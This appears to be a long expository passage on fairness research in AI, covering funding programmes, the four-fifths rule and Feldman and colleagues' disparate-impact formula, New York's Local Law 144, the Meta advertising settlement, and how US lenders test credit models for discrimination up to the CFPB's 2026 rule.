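### The UK's Fairness Innovation Challenge

The UK government asked for social research more directly. In October 2023 it opened its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which offered up to £130,000 for each winning project. It wanted "socio-technical" solutions that dealt with human and structural causes of discrimination as well as statistical bias in a model. The regulators for equality law and data protection offered guidance, which probably helped the winners a good deal, since engineers often don't know whether the law allows a correction they want to make.

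The government chose four winners in 2024. King's College London worked on hospital software that warns of cardiac arrest, the Open University on AI in higher education, and the Alan Turing Institute on AI in finance. The company Coefficient Systems worked on automated CV screening. All four projects started from a particular setting, as socially oriented researchers recommend.

The UK grants were small for the work requested. NSF's grants in 2021 started at $600,000, and the $300,000 study that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees couldn't run would have cost nearly twice the UK maximum. A team that also had to build software and analyse the law would have had to keep its social research small. Asking for "solutions" narrowed the request too, because it implied that the system was worth repairing. A team that found a hospital would do better without its warning software would have had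 trouble reporting that as a solution.

### Why fairness researchers need partners' data

A researcher studying whether a lender discriminates needs to know whom it approved, who repaid and which group each person belonged to. The lender has the first two and sometimes the third, but it has legal and commercial reasons to keep this data private.

Public datasets are a poor substitute for data from partners. One of the most popular in fairness research describes 1,000 loans made by a German bank in the 1970s. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that its standard documentation was wrong and that one code covers women who are or have been married as well as unmarried men. Researchers had been using the dataset to study discrimination against women even though they couldn't determine the sex of many of the borrowers.

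Even a lender's full records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Equalised odds requires this information because it compares how a lender treats people who would repay, including those it turns down. Researchers can estimate it from similar people who got loans, but the estimate will be wrong if the lender rejected people for reasons missing from the data. The only direct test is to lend to some of the people the lender would normally refuse. A university can suggest this experiment, but the lender has to risk the money.

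Partners that supply data help decide which questions researchers can answer, even if they never interfere in a study. A company may share records for research on explaining its scores but refuse them for research on whether landlords should see those scores.

Still, access to a company can make social research possible. Fahimi's fieldwork at a credit agency let her watch its staff at work, which a downloaded dataset would not have allowed. The agency wanted to make its processes transparent and build trust, according to the University of Klagenfurt.

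### What partners get in return

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, was the only company among the full members of the NoBIAS network. The network also had ten associated partners from outside academia, including the insurer Generali Italia and the telecoms company Vodafone. NoBIAS lists no organisation representing borrowers, patients or jobseekers.

SCHUFA received about €253,000 of the EU's money, according to *Artificial Intelligence without Bias* on Opendata, web and dolomites, a private website that republishes EU project data. It hosted a doctoral project called "Explaining white-model predictions". Klaus Broelemann, one of its contacts for that post, later co-wrote papers on making models fairer by giving some records more weight than others. According to CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence without Bias*, SCHUFA also led the report on applying the network's research to real cases. A company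 whose business is scoring people therefore had a large part in describing how the research could be useful. A debt advice charity might have chosen different cases, though this doesn't mean that SCHUFA distorted anything.

Amazon received more formal benefits. Under the 2021 terms, researchers could patent their inventions but had to give NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide licence to use them. They also had to release their code under licences that let companies build it into their own products without publishing the resulting code. Amazon could require project reports and meetings, and its staff could advise teams that asked for help. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* described companies' ability to apply the results "rapidly and efficiently" as a benefit of the programme.

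NSF also limited Amazon's role. The company didn't see or select proposals, or observe the reviews. Its advice wasn't binding, and NSF told researchers not to share confidential information with it. Researchers had to publish their results promptly, apart from delays to file patents. These rules are sensible protections against interference in a project, but they do less to limit influence on the call for proposals, which carried the names of both funders and had already determined what kind of project could win.

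### Does corporate money change the research?

Critics objected to the programme before it had made any awards. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Nature* in May 2019 that industry was trying to shape the science, morality and laws of AI, and cited the programme as an example.

Two later papers widened the criticism. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, they found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft focused on the fairness field's own main conference. They pointed out that medicine and public health consider company funding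 for evaluations of the company's own products a serious conflict of interest.

These papers make a good case for disclosing funding, but counting who received money doesn't show how it affected their research. When most researchers in a field have had some corporate support, the critics of industry will have had it too.

The evidence that funding affects research topics is fairly strong. NSF and Amazon, for example, required applicants to propose computational innovation. Amazon's own influence is much harder to show, because NSF's computer scientists might have written the same call without it. NoBIAS suggests this is possible, since its public funder let applicants choose any subject and they still proposed mostly algorithms. Applicants' training may matter as much as the source of the money.

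Evidence that funding changes findings is much weaker in fair AI research than in medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers reported favourable results more often than other studies did. The reviewers could compare many trials that asked similar questions. Fairness studies differ in their datasets, metrics and definitions, so a similar comparison would be difficult.

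Individual cases provide conflicting evidence. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published a study showing that commercial face-analysis software, including Microsoft's, misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Two years later, managers at Google, where Gebru then worked, asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She lost her job in the dispute, though Google described her departure as a resignation. Her case is evidence about employers, who have more power over a researcher than a grant-maker does; the 2021 terms, for example, gave Amazon no right to stop a paper.

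## Turning a legal test into a formula

Regulators can change what researchers study without funding it. The clearest example in fair AI research is a rule of thumb from US employment law, which computer scientists turned into a formula and then into a target for software to meet.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US agencies issued joint guidelines on the tests and other procedures employers use to hire and promote people. The four included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. The guidelines gave officials a quick way to decide which employers to examine more closely. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, agencies will generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024).

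Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the number of places is fixed, the employer could pass by selecting four more women and four fewer men, which would raise the ratio to 0.46 ÷ 0.56 = 0.82.

Much of the paragraph containing the rule is exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, officials may look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

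The exception for small numbers is essential. An employer who selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. If every applicant has a 50% chance of selection, luck alone will put the ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time with 10 men and 10 women, about 11% of the time with 100 of each, and almost never with 1,000 of each.

The rule can also miss real differences. An employer who selects 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, although a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Soon after the guidelines came out, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that the rule leads to large errors of both kinds in many situations.

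The guidelines still stand, but probably not for much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that they were unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers to make decisions by race. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the guidelines as "still in effect today". The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The EEOC doesn't seem to have issued a final rule by early December. Even if it does, other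 agencies could keep using the guidelines.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio would be 0.70 whether the employer had rejected women for lacking a licence the job requires or for failing a test unrelated to the job. As in the stockroom example, courts consider whether a requirement is related to the job, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, only after the applicants have shown a disparity.

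Even that first step takes judgement, because a court has to decide whom to compare. If a fire service in Brooklyn hires few women, the right comparison might be with its applicants, with Brooklyn's residents or with people across New York City. The court also has to choose a statistical test, and two reasonable tests sometimes give different results.

The guidelines cover job-relatedness in far more detail than the ratio. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact should show that the procedure is valid, for example with data showing that people who score well on a test also do the job well. The employer should also look for suitable alternatives as part of the same study. The Office of Legal Counsel, which considers these demands excessive, counted 34 "essential" pieces of documentation for one type of validity study. Computer scientists borrowed the four-fifths rule, which takes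 up only one paragraph of the guidelines.

A validity study needs records of how well people did the job after they were hired, which most laboratories can't get. But researchers can calculate the ratio with only a list of decisions and a column for sex or race.

### Feldman and colleagues' formula

The version of the rule that spread through computer science comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, which they presented at a major data-mining conference the following year. In their definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if

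P(selected | minority group) / P(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted any "rigid mathematical formula", and that their definition leaves out both statistical significance and an employer's ability to justify a disparity by business necessity. They then set two problems that a computer scientist could work on without a lawyer. The first was to certify that no algorithm using a given dataset could produce a ratio of 0.8 or less. The second was to alter a dataset until it would pass that test.

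Their certification method rests on the idea that if nobody can work out applicants' sex from the rest of the data, software using those data can't treat men and women very differently. To see how this connects with the ratio, suppose someone guesses that all the selected applicants among the 200 are men and all the rejected ones are women. These guesses are wrong for 40% of the men and 42% of the women. The average of these two rates, which statisticians call the balanced error rate, is 41%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

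Feldman and colleagues proved that the ratio is 0.8 or lower exactly when this error rate is no higher than

1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the minority group selected. In the example β is 0.42, so the threshold is 44.75%. The guesser's 41% is below it, which agrees with the failing ratio of 0.70. An auditor can therefore train the best available software to guess sex from the applicants' data. If its error stays above the threshold, no hiring algorithm that selects 42% of the women from those data can fail the four-fifths test. The auditor never needs to see the employer's algorithm.

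Feldman and colleagues noticed a loophole that lets a company lower β by interviewing many women it has no intention of hiring. As β falls, the threshold gets closer to the error rate of a coin toss, and discrimination becomes harder to detect.

To remove disparate impact, they ranked people within each group and gave those with the same rank the same adjusted score. A woman who scored higher than 90% of the women would get the same adjusted score as a man who scored higher than 90% of the men. A partial version moves the scores only partway, which keeps more of the original information. In their experiments, none of the three kinds of classifier they tried produced disparate impact on datasets that passed certification, and their repairs kept more accuracy than rival methods at any chosen level of fairness.

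Using this method on employment tests raises a serious legal problem. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law and also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. An employer that repaired its test scores this way might pass the four-fifths test but break the law. Feldman and colleagues noted that their approach resembled selection practices that had recently come under legal scrutiny.

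The paper was a great success as research, though. It offered a definition that seemed legally authoritative, a threshold, and a method that others could try to beat on public data.

### The objection that the rule is not the law

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this success did harm. They distinguish three meanings of "disparate impact": a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken it, and the ratio. They argue that computer scientists use the ratio in place of the other two.

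They trace the change from guidelines that describe what certain agencies will generally regard as evidence in employment cases to a computer science version in which a low ratio defines disparate impact, in any field and for any pair of groups. The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but Feldman and colleagues divide the minority's rate by the majority's. If women were the minority and the employer selected 60% of them and 42% of the men, the ratio under the guidelines would still be 0.70. Under Feldman's formula it would be 1.43, which does not count as disparate impact. This matters legally because US law on race and sex discrimination protects majorities too, as Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*.

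Watkins and colleagues were especially worried about fairness toolkits. Six of the seven they examined suggested an 80% threshold. One called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", and another applied it to differences in error rates, where it has no legal basis. They counted at least 600,000 downloads in total, but more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and which they praised for its care, so the total overstates how far the mistake had spread. However, they also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and taken the 80% from another toolkit.

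The objection is right on the main point, since no court would treat 0.79 as proof of illegal discrimination or 0.81 as proof of innocence. But Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio "irrelevant" to a legal finding and write that only regulators short of resources use the rule, and only out of court. Judges have used it too, mostly choosing between the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance, and the two often give opposite answers.

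The best defence of the ratio is that it was meant to be a screen. An official who monitors thousands of employers can calculate it in seconds from figures the employers already keep, then focus on the worst cases. The ratio also measures the size of a gap, which significance tests don't. In a sample of a million applicants, a difference of half a percentage point will be statistically significant even if it hardly matters. Tobia explains in *Disparate Statistics* that US appeals courts disagree about whether such "small" impacts count under the law.

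I would add two conditions, which the guidelines already contain in some form. Someone should check that the numbers are large enough, and a bad result should lead to questions about the job and the alternatives.

The defence also fails once engineers adjust a system until its ratio reaches 0.8, because the official then sees a pass and nobody asks whether the test was a good one.

### New York City's Local Law 144

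New York City went further than the 1978 guidelines by requiring employers to publish the ratio. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's rules require auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. There is no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the system and how to interpret the evidence. Employers may leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission.

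Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the rules count the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

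Few employers published anything. Groves and colleagues found only 19 audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In the best-known check, *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the information a job applicant would want. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

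The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools are mostly even-handed, but employers with bad results also had a strong incentive to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

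The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it weak. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

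The law created work for auditors and researchers. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to produce the figures the law requires. Their firm sells audits, so they have a financial interest in the law, but they also list problems with its impact ratios, its data and the groups it covers. Academic work has mostly examined the law itself. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), these studies cover whether employers comply, how good the audits are, and which weaknesses in the law might explain its poor results.

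That research is valuable to other cities considering copying the law. But it doesn't show whether hiring tools choose good workers or treat disabled and older applicants fairly, which the law doesn't require anyone to test. It would be unfair to blame the law for the lack of such studies, because employers weren't sharing performance records before 2023 either. Still, a vendor that has paid for the required audit has little reason to pay for a harder test that it might fail.

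### The Meta settlement

Unlike the New York law, the US government's 2022 settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, had numerical targets, deadlines and someone to check that Meta met them.

The dispute began in 2016, when ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity". The report led to lawsuits and later to charges from the federal housing department, and Facebook restricted those options for housing, job and credit adverts. In 2019, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought adverts aimed at broad audiences and found that Facebook's software still showed the adverts to very different mixes of people by race and sex, because it predicted who would respond.

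The Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts in June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system that would make the mix of people who saw a housing advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The gap between the two is called variance, and it is roughly the share of views that would have to go to a different group for them to match. If women make up 50% of an advert's eligible audience but receive 35% of its views, the variance is 15%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

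Aditya Srinivas Timmaraju and colleagues at Meta published the company's method in a 2023 conference paper. Once enough people have seen an advert, the system compares the mix of viewers with that of the eligible audience. If the two differ too much, it raises or lowers the advert's bids in the auctions that decide which advert each user sees. Meta trained the system with reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error which adjustments narrow the gap. Meta doesn't ask American users their race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

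The system succeeded by the settlement's measure. Timmaraju and colleagues reported that variance fell significantly after Meta introduced the system for all US housing adverts, and Guidehouse, the consultancy appointed to check Meta's figures, reported that the company was meeting its targets. Fairness methods rarely run on a system that large, and Meta would probably not have built this one without a lawsuit.

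Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025 by buying real adverts. They confirmed that it reduced variance, but found that it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement permits this because its measure is based on views rather than people reached, and because a company can close a gap by showing an advert less often to the group that was seeing more of it. Imana and colleagues proposed a simpler method, which in their tests reduced the gap while reaching more people in every group at a lower cost.

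The targets therefore encouraged good engineering on a narrow question, and because the terms were public, outsiders could test the result and try to improve on it. New York's published ratios rarely allow this, since a reader can't rerun the audit. The targets didn't measure whether anyone found a home. They also started from the advertiser's chosen audience, so a landlord who advertised only in mostly white neighbourhoods could have a variance of zero.

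## Regulating by inspection without naming a test: US lending

American lenders were scoring applicants statistically decades before computer scientists took up fairness. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in mortgages and other housing loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in all credit, including credit cards, car loans and business loans. Regulators expected lenders to check their models for discrimination under these laws but, unlike New York City or the Justice Department in the Meta case, never prescribed a measure or a target.

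Outsiders knew little about this checking until Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people who do it or oversee it, in a study presented in June 2026. By main role, they were 11 engineers, ten vendors and other outside specialists, seven lawyers and seven regulators. They came from dozens of organisations, but none came from small lenders or state regulators. Most of the more than 100 people approached did not take part, and lenders with weak programmes were probably less willing to talk. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its lending rules in April 2026.

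### Why inspections mattered more than lawsuits

Financial regulators supervise lenders, which means they inspect them routinely. They can send examiners into a lender's offices without a complaint or any suspicion of discrimination. The examiners look for evidence of discrimination and tell the lender to correct any weaknesses they find. If the lender doesn't, the regulator can start formal enforcement. In employment, the EEOC almost always waits for a worker to complain, and a rejected applicant seldom knows how the hiring software treated other applicants.

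Every participant who worked at a lender covered by these laws described a team responsible for fair lending. A lawyer at one lender said "we go through fair lending exams all the time" and explained that the lender searched for fairer models more to avoid an unpleasant exam than because it worried about litigation. A vendor said "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart". Another outside specialist had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and expected none until the law required it.

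Exams plausibly have this effect because an examiner comes regularly and asks to see the records, whereas a borrower who sues must first suspect discrimination and then find evidence, which can take years. One lawyer pointed out that a company that tests its models when no law requires it may increase its legal risk, since it could create evidence against itself. But once examiners expect a test, the company also takes a risk by not having one.

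Enforcement still mattered. Fair lending staff used other lenders' settlements to persuade their own employers to raise standards, so exams probably worked partly because they could lead to penalties.

This is a striking contrast with New York's hiring law, under which investigators found few published audits. But those investigators worked through a list of employers, while Black and colleagues interviewed volunteers about work that lenders keep confidential. The interviews are good evidence of why lenders test, although they can't show how much fairer the loans became.

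The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, sex, age, religion, national origin, marital status and income from public assistance. According to one engineer, firms mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex and were "not very interested" in the rest, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Companies that only sell credit scores to lenders fall outside the examination system.

### From a new model to a file for the examiner

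A bank that wants to introduce a new model for approving personal loans would probably start by rating the model's risk. The more directly a model affects customers, the higher its rating, so a model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the most thorough review.

The fair lending team then reviews the variables. It removes race, sex and obvious stand-ins for them, and asks whether each remaining variable has a sensible connection with repaying a loan. It also checks whether any variable is closely correlated with a protected characteristic. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables that are acceptable, need more analysis or are banned.

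This review mainly guards against disparate treatment. It examines variables one at a time, so it can miss harmless-looking variables that together reveal a person's race or sex. Feldman and colleagues' certification method would catch these because it tries to predict sex from all the data at once.

If the model has a high risk rating, the team next tests its results for disparate impact. It might calculate the impact ratio, or the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If one group averages 680 and another 640, and the standard deviation is 80, the standardised mean difference is 0.5. Lenders chose their own measures and the thresholds for acting on them.

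One lender instead considered its fair lending risk low if the model predicted that Black borrowers would default about as often as they had in the past. This check is close to calibration. Like equalised odds, it takes past defaults as given, even if higher interest rates helped to cause them.

When the team finds a disparity it considers too large, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Most participants described a method called drop-one, in which the team removes one variable, retrains the model, puts the variable back and tries the next. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

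The fair lending team usually can't insist on the fairer model. An executive may decide it costs too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. If the lender wants to launch a model with a disparate impact, the team writes a justification for the examiner. It describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, and explains why the lender turned down any alternatives.

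### Estimating race from a surname and an address

A lender can't compare racial groups without knowing or estimating each applicant's race. Mortgage applicants can disclose theirs, but lenders generally lack this information for other loans. They estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

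The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, ignoring other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 27%. When calculating approval rates, the lender can count this person as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a white one.

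The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Its errors can lead a lender to underestimate or overestimate the gap in approval rates between groups. Mixing up members of two groups tends to make their approval rates look more alike than they are. But the people whom the method rates as most likely to be Black often live in segregated neighbourhoods, and if those neighbourhoods are also poorer, the estimated gap may be too large.

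BISG became normal largely because a paper the CFPB published in 2014 indicated that lenders could use it, though the paper didn't require them to. Lenders had been nervous about collecting data on race, and BISG let them test without asking for it. They could also expect examiners to accept the estimates.

This is the best example in the study of guidance making practice more consistent. But lenders that can rely on estimates have less reason to ask borrowers for their race, and the method doesn't help with characteristics such as disability, which can't be inferred from a surname and address.

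### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Regulators gave much less help in choosing between an accurate model and a slightly less accurate but fairer one. Suppose a bank's best model, model A, has an impact ratio of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.780. This AUC means that if the bank picks at random one past borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, model A will rank the one who repaid as the better risk 78% of the time. The fair lending team then finds model B, which has an impact ratio of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.775.

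If both models approve half of white applicants, model A approves 37% of Black applicants and model B approves 43%, which is 60 more approvals per 1,000 Black applicants. But model B ranks five fewer pairs correctly per 1,000, a relative loss of about 0.6%. A firm that tolerates no loss of performance rejects model B, while one that tolerates a 1% loss accepts it. Both firms could tell an examiner that they had searched for an alternative.

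Many of the firms in the study tolerated very little change, and a former regulator recalled several that tolerated none. One vendor, who called the question of tolerances "the source of half of my misery in life", said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

Arguing over a millionth of a point makes no statistical sense. If the bank tested model A on 5,000 past loans, of which 500 had defaulted, the margin of error on its AUC would be roughly ±0.02. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but still could not come close to detecting a difference of a millionth.

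A small loss of accuracy can still be expensive, though. Suppose model B's loans default 0.1 percentage points more often, and the bank loses half the value of each loan that defaults. On $1 billion of lending, that would cost $500,000 a year if the loans lasted a year. Some lenders did forecast the cost in dollars. That seems a better basis for the decision than AUC because executives can see how much the bank would lose.

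Another outside specialist noticed that lenders would let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a smaller decline that would reduce a disparity. The cases differ because lenders tolerate the first decline to avoid the trouble of rebuilding the model. But a lender that routinely accepts larger declines can't easily claim that one of 0.6% threatens its business.

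### The law on less discriminatory models

Until 2026, the official interpretation of the CFPB's lending regulation allowed a practice with unequal effects if it served a genuine business purpose that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less unequal way, as quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A firm that rejected model B could cite the words "as well", and one that accepted it could cite "reasonably".

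Other official documents used different wording. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which four of the fair lending study's six authors wrote with the law professor Pauline Kim, found that federal agencies had variously asked, in joint guidance, for alternatives that were "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to "serve the same purpose". None of these documents discussed how much an alternative could cost.

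A few clues from enforcement suggest that regulators expected lenders to give up some money. The CFPB investigated the lending arms of Honda and Toyota over policies that let car dealers add a markup to borrowers' interest rates. In each case it identified three possible alternatives, all of which would have reduced the lender's revenue. One lawyer in the interviews didn't think lenders had to make "unprofitable decisions", but the two views are compatible, because a loan can earn less and still be profitable.

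Legal scholars who favour a duty to search rely on a finding from computer science called model multiplicity. Most prediction problems have many models that perform about equally well overall but differ in whom they approve. A lender that deploys the first good model it finds may therefore be causing a disparity it could have avoided without reducing overall performance.

Computer scientists have begun to treat the search for less discriminatory models as a mathematical problem. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) developed a method for finding the least discriminatory model of a simple kind that meets a lender's performance requirements. The method can also prove that no better model of that kind exists. Such a proof would be valuable to an examiner, who otherwise can't tell whether a lender found no better model because none exists or because it barely looked.

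*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that a purely quantitative definition of such an algorithm won't work, and that the legal definition must also include a standard of reasonableness. Someone who already knows which past borrowers repaid can build a model that looks both fairer and more accurate on those borrowers but fails on new ones. A lawyer could therefore present a model as a better alternative even though no bank should use it. A mathematical search for alternatives also requires someone to specify how much performance the lender may lose, and regulators had not done so.

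### What firms did without a prescribed method

Some lenders used this freedom well. One engineer's firm built as many alternative models as its search budget allowed and used demographic data only to compare the finished candidates. Its lawyers approved the method because the data didn't directly enter the models. Another engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and found them "way more impactful" than drop-one. Black and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved methods might have prevented such experiments.

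Other lenders did as little as they thought examiners would accept. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many were more interested in giving "a credible performance" of a search than in finding a better model. One lawyer's firm often did no statistical testing on models that used ordinary credit data. It considered such models easy to justify, and didn't know what it would change if it found a disparity.

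Doing the minimum seems to have been more common, though the study doesn't count the firms of each kind. Many participants used drop-one as their main or only method, and a former regulator said that removing or changing variables "tends to be as far as companies go". Drop-one produces only 15 alternatives for a model with 15 variables, and if there are 500, removing any one of them may hardly change the model because the others contain much of the same information. Engineers at several firms said drop-one no longer worked for modern models.

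Several participants wanted the CFPB to set a numerical tolerance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law and algorithms, also reports that practitioners wanted clearer guidance on what counts as a sufficient alternative. A tolerance of 1% would have forced the strict firm in the example to accept model B. It might also have encouraged a firm that already tolerated 2% to tolerate less.

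### Why many published methods go unused

Another reason for lenders to avoid newer methods was that many use race or sex to reduce the disparity. A bank using Feldman and colleagues' repair or Hardt and colleagues' adjustment could treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their race, which looks very much like disparate treatment.

Many lenders also avoided methods that use race only while training the model and ignore it when scoring applicants. One lawyer said people in the industry don't think they can directly factor demographics into building a model, even to make it less discriminatory. Black and colleagues think this reading of the law is too cautious, though they leave the legal argument to other work. Even if they are right, a bank's lawyer has to consider what a court might decide, and in the New Haven firefighters' case a well-meant correction lost in court.

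Because of this caution, lenders often barred a model's developers from seeing demographic data and had a separate team test the results. At one firm the developers weren't allowed to see those results either, so when the testers told them to change the model, they "wouldn't know how to change it". One engineer left a job partly because the testers would hardly talk to the developers.

A few firms were loosening the separation. One gave developers a tool that estimated a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The firm limited how often they could use the tool, because a developer who tried 150 versions of a model could start to work out the demographic information from the results.

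Computer scientists are well equipped to study how many estimates developers can see under this arrangement before they learn too much. Privacy researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which someone learns individuals' secrets by querying a database many times. But fairness papers typically assume that the person correcting a model can see all the data.

Black and colleagues identify other gaps between research and practice. Lenders work with estimates of race, but researchers have studied the resulting measurement errors less than other topics. Lenders also have to consider many groups, which one engineer described as a "2 by 7 matrix", while research typically considers two or four. A change that helps Black women may increase the gap for Asian men, so correcting all the disparities together is difficult. Theorists have studied this problem a good deal, but their work hasn't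 yet led to tools that lenders can readily use.

These gaps exist partly because supervision is confidential. Lenders can speak more frankly to examiners when nobody else will see the file, but researchers then can't learn which problems lenders are struggling with.

### The April 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special lending programmes.

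Before the regulation changed, the CFPB had announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", which in practice ended its reviews of possible disparate impact. Black and colleagues see this as a weakness of relying on examiners' discretion, since a new administration can change what examiners look for without passing a law or writing a regulation.

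The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. It reads those words as referring to the reason for a lender's decision, not its effects. When the Federal Reserve added disparate impact to the regulation in 1977, it relied on Congress's reports and debates, which the bureau considers a poor substitute for the text. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds the constitutional argument that the old rule could push lenders to balance their decisions by race.

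GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the bureau also expects lenders to save money and perhaps pass some of the savings on to borrowers. The bureau said it lacked the data to quantify the savings, and acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. The industry group America's Credit Unions welcomed the change in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* as a way to reduce uncertainty and avoid "chilling innovative, inclusive credit programs".

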